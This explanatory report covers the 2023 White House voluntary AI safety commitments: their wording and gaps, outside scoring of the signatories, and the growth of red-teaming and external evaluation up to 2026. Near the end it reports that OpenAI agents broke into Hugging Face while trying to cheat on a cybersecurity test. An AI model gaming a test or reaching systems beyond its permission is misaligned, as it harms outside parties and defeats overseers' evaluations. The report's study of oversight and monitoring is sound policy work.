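# Voluntary AI safety commitments by frontier firms: what was promised, what changed since 2023, and why

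## The eight promises of July 2023 and what the firms already did

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test, secure and report on their systems. The commitments themselves include no penalty for companies that break them. The best-known set dates from July 21, 2023, when seven American companies agreed to eight promises at the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. The Biden administration intended the promises to apply until binding rules were in place.

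A company can keep a promise of this kind without changing anything it does. If it already hires outsiders to test its models, a pledge to do so describes its existing practice. The pledge makes a difference only if it leads the company to do work it would not otherwise have done. That includes continuing work it would later have dropped under pressure from rivals.

Most of the promises concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable available. In mid-2023 those models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the output is good. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on other machines and remove the developer's restrictions. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a model for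 dangerous abilities and failures. Staff or outside testers might try to get a chatbot to help with a pathogen, or check whether the model can find exploitable holes in software.

### From a meeting in May to sixteen signatories

The Biden administration had used voluntary measures before, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The July promises came six months after that framework, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) pointed out, and two months after another White House announcement on responsible AI.

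In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House then hosted another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, at the companies' request, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In June Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco. Officials also consulted twenty other governments, including Japan, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom, while they developed the list of commitments.

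Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on July 21. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), Biden told the public that the seven had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe. Fortune (2023) described the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration, and OpenAI wrote that the White House "coordinated" the process. Both words suggest bargaining, and the companies had agreed to every line of the list, which matters when judging how demanding it is.

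The September group was more mixed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Nvidia designs chips, Scale AI supplies training data, and Adobe and Salesforce are mainly software companies. Apple signed on July 26, 2024, as it prepared to release Apple Intelligence. The administration announced the signature in a progress report on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Experts still doubted that the pledges had any force, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant* (2024).

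### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the July 2023 commitments, groups the eight promises under safety, security and trust. The table summarizes them and adds the main thing each leaves up to the signatory.

| Promise | What a signatory undertakes | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, with independent experts among the testers, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | What the company must do with bad results |
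| 2. Sharing information | Set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards; engage with governments, academia and civil society | Which facts a company must share, and when |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it, run a program to detect insider threats, store the weights securely | Any outside security standard; weights the company has chosen to release |
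| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | How much to pay and which flaws count |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Develop watermarks or origin data for audio and images, and a tool to check them | Text, and content that people can readily recognize as AI-made |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish safety tests, limitations and societal risks for each significant new release | Dangerous findings that the company judges irresponsible to publish |
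| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritize work on bias, discrimination and privacy; protect children | Any budget or output |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer; back training for students and workers | Any budget or output |

The promises get vaguer further down the list. An outsider could check whether a company published a report with a model or opened a bounty program, but nobody could show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

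White House summaries were also broader than the text the companies agreed to. In the September fact sheet, the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", but the full text limits this commitment to certain new models. They also commit in the fact sheet to ensuring that users know when content is AI-generated, but the full text covers only sound and images. Ee and O'Brien noticed the same gap in the July announcement. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for GovAI, a research organization on AI governance, they noted that disinformation campaigns built on AI-written text would remain a concern. Text is technically harder to watermark, but they could not tell whether the companies left it out for that reason.

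### Where the promises stop

Where the July promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises on testing and reporting therefore covered only future models, and none that the seven companies were selling when they signed.

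Which later models the promises cover depends on the word "current", which the companies did not define. If it means July 2023, almost every major model released since then is in scope. If it means the time of each release, a company in third place could keep releasing models without the red-teaming promise ever applying, because none would be stronger than the leader's. The list of named models supports the July 2023 reading but does not settle the question.

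The White House set a different threshold for the September signatories. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This rule is stricter for a company well behind the leaders. Salesforce, for example, would sooner or later build something stronger than its own best model, even if it never surpassed GPT-4. The rule still exempts every smaller or cheaper model a company releases alongside its best one.

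The September text also adds qualifiers to July's. Signatories red-team "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and they examine the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new line in the preamble assigns companies different responsibilities according to their role in developing AI. These are reasonable allowances for a business that adapts other people's models, but they also make it easier for a signatory to decide that a test does not apply to it. Apart from these additions and the changed scope, the eight promises are nearly word for word the same.

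In both versions the companies "intend" the promises to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither version sets a deadline for any of the eight promises, names a body to check progress or specifies a consequence for failure. Fortune noted on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported that the commitments were not enforceable and created no new regulation.

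Ee and O'Brien found that the red-teaming promise does not connect test results to the decision to release a model, which is probably the most serious omission for safety. The companies did not agree to require that senior managers see the results before approving a launch, or that outside experts test the final version of a model rather than an earlier one that further training will alter. A company could run all the promised tests, get alarming results, release the model anyway and still comply with the wording of its first promise.

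### How much of the list was existing practice

Several of the promises build on things companies were already doing. A company can fulfil the promise on outside reports by including AI systems in its "existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders who report flaws. To detect insider threats to model weights, each company promised to match the protection it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The standard is therefore the company's own security, even if that is poor, and companies with excellent security already had strong commercial reasons to extend it to model weights. The red-teaming clause begins with the companies' acknowledgment that such testing is "essential for building successful products", which is a reason to do it even without a promise to the White House.

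The government had also begun some work. Ee and O'Brien, citing the White House adviser Anne Neuberger, reported that federal officials had briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity before the announcement. The signatories were to develop and adopt standards through a forum, and these could include NIST's framework, which had been public for half a year.

OpenAI presented its commitments largely as a continuation of existing work. In *Moving AI governance forward*, its statement on signing, it promised to "continue to pilot and refine" governance practices for its models and "continue to invest" in research that could inform regulation, such as techniques for assessing dangerous capabilities. According to its website, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method for aligning a model with human values, in 2022. A general promise to advance AI safety research therefore required little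 new work from Anthropic.

The last promise, on society's greatest challenges, is the easiest to keep by doing business as usual. Godsoe, in *US Voluntary AI Rules*, a personal blog, called it the most convenient item for the commercial interests of the people who negotiated the list. He admits the remark is cynical, but it is hard to fault, because a company that sells its model to hospitals or drug makers arguably fulfills the promise with every contract.

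The seven companies did not share a practice on open release, which makes it a useful check on this reading. Meta had let the public download and modify some of its most advanced models. Most of the others held theirs back, some citing the risk of misuse. The promises contain no rule on when a company should release its model weights. The security promise covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so both Meta and its more cautious rivals could sign without changing course. The list is specific only where the companies could agree, which is about what one would expect from a text that all seven had to accept.

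Some of the promises were new. The watermarking promise applies to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", so at least some signatories had yet to build one. The promise to publish a report on every significant new model, including the results of adversarial tests, created a definite and recurring duty. The promise of a shared forum was also partly new. Five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They had presumably been preparing it before they signed, since five days is too short to found an association from scratch. They may have done so because they knew the promise was coming, or they may have wanted a forum regardless.

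All of this is inferred from the wording of the commitments, one signatory's press statement and a few known facts about the others. It is good evidence that the drafters expected companies to build on what they had, but much weaker evidence about any particular company, because one signatory's existing practice could easily have been additional effort for another. For example, we can't infer from an "existing" bug bounty at Google or Microsoft that Inflection, a young start-up that had just raised $1.3 billion, had one too.

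### The case for starting with promises

In its July document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. By September it was calling them "an important bridge to government action".

The argument for seeking voluntary promises before binding rules was mainly about time. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, said that executive orders, regulations and legislation would all take a while to finalize, and that in the meantime the promises provided "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later rules. The White House did act quickly, getting seven companies to sign about two months after the May meeting with the chief executives, and few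 legislatures could move that fast.

Supporters also saw the list as a minimum that lawmakers could make compulsory. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' ongoing discussions around the world about new laws. Although only seven companies had signed, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that they included most of the actors with the relevant expertise (CNAS 2023). Ee and O'Brien thought White House backing might also calm fears that companies would break antitrust law by cooperating on safety.

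Early reactions were lukewarm, even among people who welcomed the deal. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Inflection, which had just signed, called it a "small but positive first step". Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also called it an important first step and singled out the commitment to thorough testing. Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, complained that the administration's work on AI risk had consisted mostly of "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks", and said that anything more would need Congress and an international agreement that went beyond principles.

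The doubt that has held up best came from Ee and O'Brien, who wrote that it remained to be seen whether the promises would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". A list of practices that companies have publicly accepted is easier to write into law than one they are fighting, but a government that can point to sixteen signatures is also under less pressure to legislate. The argument that voluntary promises are faster than legislation holds either way, but the argument that they set a floor depended on someone adding to them later.

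### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after taking office, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), and then told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias". He could not revoke the voluntary commitments, because companies had made them. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, still lists both 2023 rounds as "adopted" and shows no withdrawal. This is modest evidence, since a tracker could miss a quiet withdrawal. The commitments did lose the administration that had sponsored them, and the official texts are now on an archive site under a banner that describes the material as "frozen in time".

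With the commitments no longer sponsored by the White House, outsiders had to check whether companies still stood by them. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. They had been on a page that Anthropic set up to show how it was meeting its pledges. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 pledges over sixteen months. The deleted promises included sharing information on managing AI risks and researching bias and discrimination. Pledges on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery stayed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that the company was working on a fix and that it still followed the commitments.

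Anthropic did put the White House commitments back. A copy of the page from August 28, 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of pledges. Another archived copy also includes them and is dated November 19, 2024, but it describes the company's Economic Index, which launched in February 2025. The date therefore cannot be right for the whole page, and the copy cannot show what was online in March. In that copy, Anthropic links each practice it describes to other pledges, chiefly a G7 code of conduct and two sets of promises made in Seoul, and mentions the 2023 commitments only in the list at the end. The episode looks more like careless web editing than a retreat, though an attempt to drop a promise quietly would look much the same at first, and the correction came after an outside group had complained.

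The clause on how long the promises last has become harder to apply. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The framework covers how the company evaluates its models for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents, which overlaps a good deal with the promises on red-teaming and security. The signatories never specified whether a state law counts as regulation of "substantially the same issues", so they could now disagree about whether part of the 2023 list has lapsed.

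On June 2, 2026, a US executive order returned to a voluntary approach, asking AI companies to submit their models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

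## How outsiders scored the signatories

No official body checks whether the companies kept their July 2023 promises, so journalists, academics and campaign groups have tried to check, either by asking the companies or by searching the companies' publications.

### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers also commented. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Heikkilä found evidence that companies had red-teamed models, worked on watermarks and invested in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, encouraging outside reports of flaws and publishing reports.

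The weaker areas oblige a company to tell outsiders something or listen to them, whereas a company can fund safety research largely on its own terms. The survey is weak evidence for this pattern, though, because Heikkilä relied on brief replies the companies wrote about themselves and covered fewer than half of the fifteen that had signed by then.

A company's willingness to repeat a promise seems to be a poor guide to its record. FedScoop later asked all sixteen signatories whether they planned to stick to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they did, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. But when Wang and colleagues scored the companies on published evidence, Anthropic got 80% and Microsoft 73%, while Inflection and Scale AI got 37% each.

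AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices and commitments, was critical too, as the newsletter Transformer reported.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the most detailed check. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and took the wording of each from the White House text. The promise on outside reports of flaws became two indicators, and the one on public reporting became seven. With sixteen companies, that made 480 judgments.

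A company got a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Otherwise it got zero, so a zero can mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work but didn't publish evidence of it. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They read blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. They also used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find material they had missed.

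The scores use evidence collected through December 31, 2024. Indicators about a particular model apply to the company's flagship on that date, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. The scores therefore describe the companies as they were almost two years ago.

The White House text does not define success for any of the promises, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own criteria. For the seventh promise, for example, which commits companies to "protecting children", they looked for partnerships with organizations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual abuse, and for tools or designs that make AI harder to misuse for exploitation. These criteria are sensible, but the promise does not mention them, and a company that protected children in some other way could fail to earn the point.

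The researchers also credited helpful steps when a company's other practices worked against those steps. Meta received the point on children for its partnerships, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this "substantial agreement", which seems generous. Companies earned points on about half of the judgments, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The 117 disagreements average roughly seven per company, enough to make small gaps in the ranking meaningless, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic on a 30-point scale.

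### The scores

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before it.

Some points were automatic. Eight of the sixteen companies, including Anthropic and IBM, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so the researchers gave each all four points for marking AI-made content. Amazon got one automatic point, for audio. A company that made only text models and published no evidence about anything else would therefore have scored 4 out of 30. Apple, which had image models and earned nothing for marking their output, also scored 4.

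The table gives the scores Wang and colleagues published for each company. The last column gives those scores recalculated without the indicators that did not apply to a company's products.

| Company | Signed | Printed score | Applicable indicators only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 73% |
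| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 66% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% | 42% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% | 35% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 27% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% | 30% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% | 27% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% | 37% |
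| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 13% |

Without the automatic points, the average score drops from 52.5% to about 49%. Companies in the lower half of the table account for most of that drop, so the published scores understate the differences between signatories.

In other places the scoring was too harsh. Firms could keep the fourth promise by either starting a bounty for AI flaws or extending an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as separate indicators. Google had added AI to its existing program, which is all the text requires, and got half marks.

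The researchers chose Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship model, though it is a small model that arguably never crossed the July text's "industry frontier" threshold. The scores are better read as a measure of how well each company documented the listed practices than as a judgment of which companies broke their promises.

### Reconciling the figures

The overall average in Wang and colleagues' abstract is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version. The printed company scores average 52.5%. The full grid of 480 judgments adds up to 256 points, or 53.3%, the same average given in the body of the paper. Neither set of scores produces 54%.

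The grid contains four more points than the printed scores. One is Scale AI's point for sharing information with other companies, which it does not receive in the written explanation of its scores. The other three are Palantir's and concern model weights. They barely change the overall average but account for a larger discrepancy in the security scores.

The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. This promise had three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 points in total. The researchers found evidence for eight points, or 17%. In the detailed scores, they also gave Palantir all three points automatically because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which brings the total to eleven points, or 22.9%. Yet they list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, and they write that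 no company got full marks. Both statements fit only the 17% figure.

The lower figure is better to quote because it counts only points that rest on evidence. Excluding Palantir would be cleaner still and gives 18%. By any of these figures, most signatories published almost nothing about how they guard their model weights. Some may have had good reasons, because a detailed account of security measures can help someone steal the weights.

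The weighting of the promises has a limited effect on the results. Public reporting counts three and a half times as much in the total as outside reports of flaws, because it has seven indicators and they have two. Weighting all eight promises equally, using the published average for each, lowers the overall average to 49%, but OpenAI stays first and Apple last. The only change near the top is that Microsoft overtakes Google.

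### Why the first signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 40.7%. The 44.6% and 40.7% averages come from the grid with the extra points for Palantir and Scale AI. With the printed scores, they would be 42.9% and 39.3%.

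Wang and colleagues thought it possible but not very likely that the first group's extra time to publish explained the difference between the groups, since both had more than fifteen months. They hypothesize instead that the first group's "business practices better align with the commitments".

The companies that joined in September signed a list that the first seven had already accepted. That list suited developers of large models better than it suited Nvidia or Scale AI. Wang and colleagues criticized this one-size-fits-all approach and recommended separate commitments for companies with different roles.

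The first group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection, so the two comparisons are nearly the same. Inflection signed on the same day as the others but scored 37%, below the September average. If taking part in July had been what mattered, it should have done better. Company size and experience with frontier models look like stronger explanations. But Inflection is only one company, and it was disrupted when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024.

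Forum members scored higher partly because membership itself earned points. The researchers treated it as evidence that a company shared information with rivals and belonged to a body that circulates information about risks, so all six members got the points for both indicators. Without those indicators, the gap between members and the other companies narrows from 35 percentage points to about 32, so most of it comes from other evidence.

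Membership may also have helped companies keep their promises, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Alternatively, companies with large safety teams may be more likely to join. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, well after signing the commitments. Scores from a single date cannot separate the two explanations.

If the researchers' hypothesis is right, the companies that scored best were those that had to change least to keep their promises. The researchers did not test this, which would have required scoring the same companies as they were in mid-2023.

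### A report card from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers AI safety more broadly than the White House list. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, and the highest grade was a C+.

Letter grades from a panel can reflect how well a company does something, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot. But the grades depend on what the reviewers consider adequate, and the institute that runs the index is an advocacy group. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it probably expects more of AI companies than they expect of themselves. Mistral, a French developer, has objected to the index.

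The institute's advocacy is a reason to look at the standards behind a grade, but it does not make the grade wrong. A C+ would be consistent with OpenAI's 83% even if the two checks had not been a year and a half apart. The 83% means that OpenAI had documented 25 of 30 practices drawn from promises it had agreed to, and a company could keep all of a modest set of promises and still deserve a low grade for safety.

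### Disclosure, conduct and additional effort

A disclosure score can overstate or understate what a company did. Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it got no points for red-teaming because it had not published enough about what the exercises covered or how it had organized them. Stability AI got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Salesforce quite possibly tested its systems more thoroughly than Stability AI did.

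Salesforce had not promised to publish those details in the form the researchers needed. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, requires companies to tell the public what they have done. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be keeping the other seven without leaving public evidence, but argue that public disclosure is still a fair test for such prominent promises. That is a reasonable demand on companies, but a low score may reflect poor communication or legal caution rather than a failure to keep the promise.

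A well-written document can also earn a company a point for weak work, because the researchers could not inspect what happened inside the company. But they did reject some of the claims that eight signatories, including Amazon, Google and Meta, had made in published accounts of what they had done about the commitments. Meta, for example, said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and looked for information Meta had shared beyond what it had made public.

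Even a complete and accurate record of what companies did would not show how much of it they did only because of the promises. The researchers told their search tool to look for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and they accepted some evidence that was older still. Meta earned points for climate research and AI education based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce earned its point for protecting children based on one from 2019. Both companies were entitled to these points because the promises do not require anything new, but the promises cannot have caused work that the companies had already described before signing.

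Companies also earned points for things they had strong reasons to do anyway. All sixteen described what their models or systems could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Companies have to tell potential customers what their products are for.

Acting after signing does not show that a company acted because of its promise, either. The signatories promised to join a forum on safety standards, and all of them joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-run group that did not exist when the first companies signed. But many organizations that had signed nothing joined too, so the signatories might well have joined without the promise.

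Estimating additional effort would require scoring the same companies before and after they signed, and also scoring developers outside the sixteen signatories, such as Mistral and xAI. If a practice spread among signatories after July 2023 but not among the others, that would be decent evidence that the promises had worked. It would not be proof, because companies that agree to sign may differ from the rest in other ways, but it would be better evidence than a single round of scores.

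The companies could supply some of the missing evidence themselves. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify whether they had done anything they would not have done otherwise. They cited Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments, which matches each pledge to the company's practices, as a good example of disclosure. The White House pledges disappeared from that page for a time in 2025. Even a complete list of this kind would show additional effort only if it also included when each practice began and what the company had planned before it signed.

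## Red-teaming and outside testing before release

Since the July 2023 promises, companies' work has grown most visibly in testing, which was already under way when they signed. According to the system card OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts had probed the model in fields that included cybersecurity and biological risk. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other machines and gather resources, and found it ineffective at both. Anthropic had published a red-teaming paper in 2022, based on nearly 39,000 attempts by hired workers to draw harmful answers from its models. Microsoft had run an AI red team since 2018.

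At least three of the seven companies, then, were already doing the red-teaming they promised, but the outside testing was limited. The center's testers did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune it (train it further) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The team later became the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which has since written that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called that work informal pilots and had no formal arrangement at the time for access to later models.

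### Who tested for every listed risk

Wang and colleagues split the red-teaming promise into three indicators: testing by staff, testing by outsiders, and coverage of every listed risk, including biological dangers, self-replication and bias. They found enough published evidence of the third for only two of the sixteen signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The gap is easy to excuse for the companies that joined in September 2023, because they committed to test only for risks relevant to the model. Adobe, for example, has little reason to test whether an image generator can help someone make nerve agents. The July text had no such exception, and five of the seven companies that signed it, including Google and Microsoft, did not show full coverage.

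One of the gaps was testing for self-replication. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a year after the signing that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did assess its models for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor. A model that spread by breaking into other computers would need those abilities, but one that rented a server might not. The promise also lists self-replication separately from cyber risks.

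### From testing models to reviewing companies

Governments were the first important new testers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. That November, the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, released their first joint evaluation, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it needs the developer's consent.

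In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The models were already public, so this was not testing before release.

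METR's work changed the most. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. For the review, METR saw internal materials, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. The next month METR (2025) reported that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before release. It also announced a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time. In March 2026 it red-teamed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own).

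The plan produced a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. To find out whether agents could intentionally cause harm inside the companies that run them, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also let METR read the models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. METR surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. The 2023 promise contains nothing like this because its drafters were thinking of what the public might do with a released model.

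The table compares two tests that METR ran, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and a later one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) summarized the later test in September.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model copy itself and gather resources? | Has AI dramatically sped up Anthropic's own AI research, or would this model do so? |
| Access | No final version, no fine-tuning | Ten business days through the API, the connection that software uses to query a model |
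| Arrangement | Informal pilot | Unpaid agreement |
| Who wrote the account in the system card | OpenAI | METR drafted it, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text |

The later test was more formal and addressed a harder question, but it was narrow. METR used five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR did not try to determine whether Opus 5.5 had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or whether it had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). A test of this kind covers one danger, so a company that wants outsiders to cover the whole 2023 list needs several testers.

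### Short tests and hidden results

The promise sets no minimum time for testing. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the paper, "We basically failed at the process," and said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

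In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. The company said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That explanation is believable for tests a computer can score, but less convincing for the part of red-teaming in which experts look for problems nobody has thought to test for.

Outside investigators had little time even after a serious accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to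 AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

Outsiders who are not invited to test models see much less. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer in 2024 that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, the public did not know the results or exactly what the companies had tested for. That October, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

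Evaluators with access can publish some of what they see, on terms that vary by project. Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary. The four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the *Frontier Risk Report*, but they had no control over the rest of the text. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

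These terms have not kept METR from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier evidence that people answer such surveys badly.

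In November, an assessment by METR showed the limits of outside testing. METR had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

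Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. Both reasons may well be true, and both favor redaction, so a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which mattered more.

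The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can read that disagreement, which is an improvement on 2023, but must take much of the reasoning on trust.

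### The promise to let evaluators inside

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises and can follow a model through training, whereas ordinary testers get a nearly finished product. Amodei said embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

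*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 22 that OpenAI had published four areas for assessment and seven principles. The principles included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

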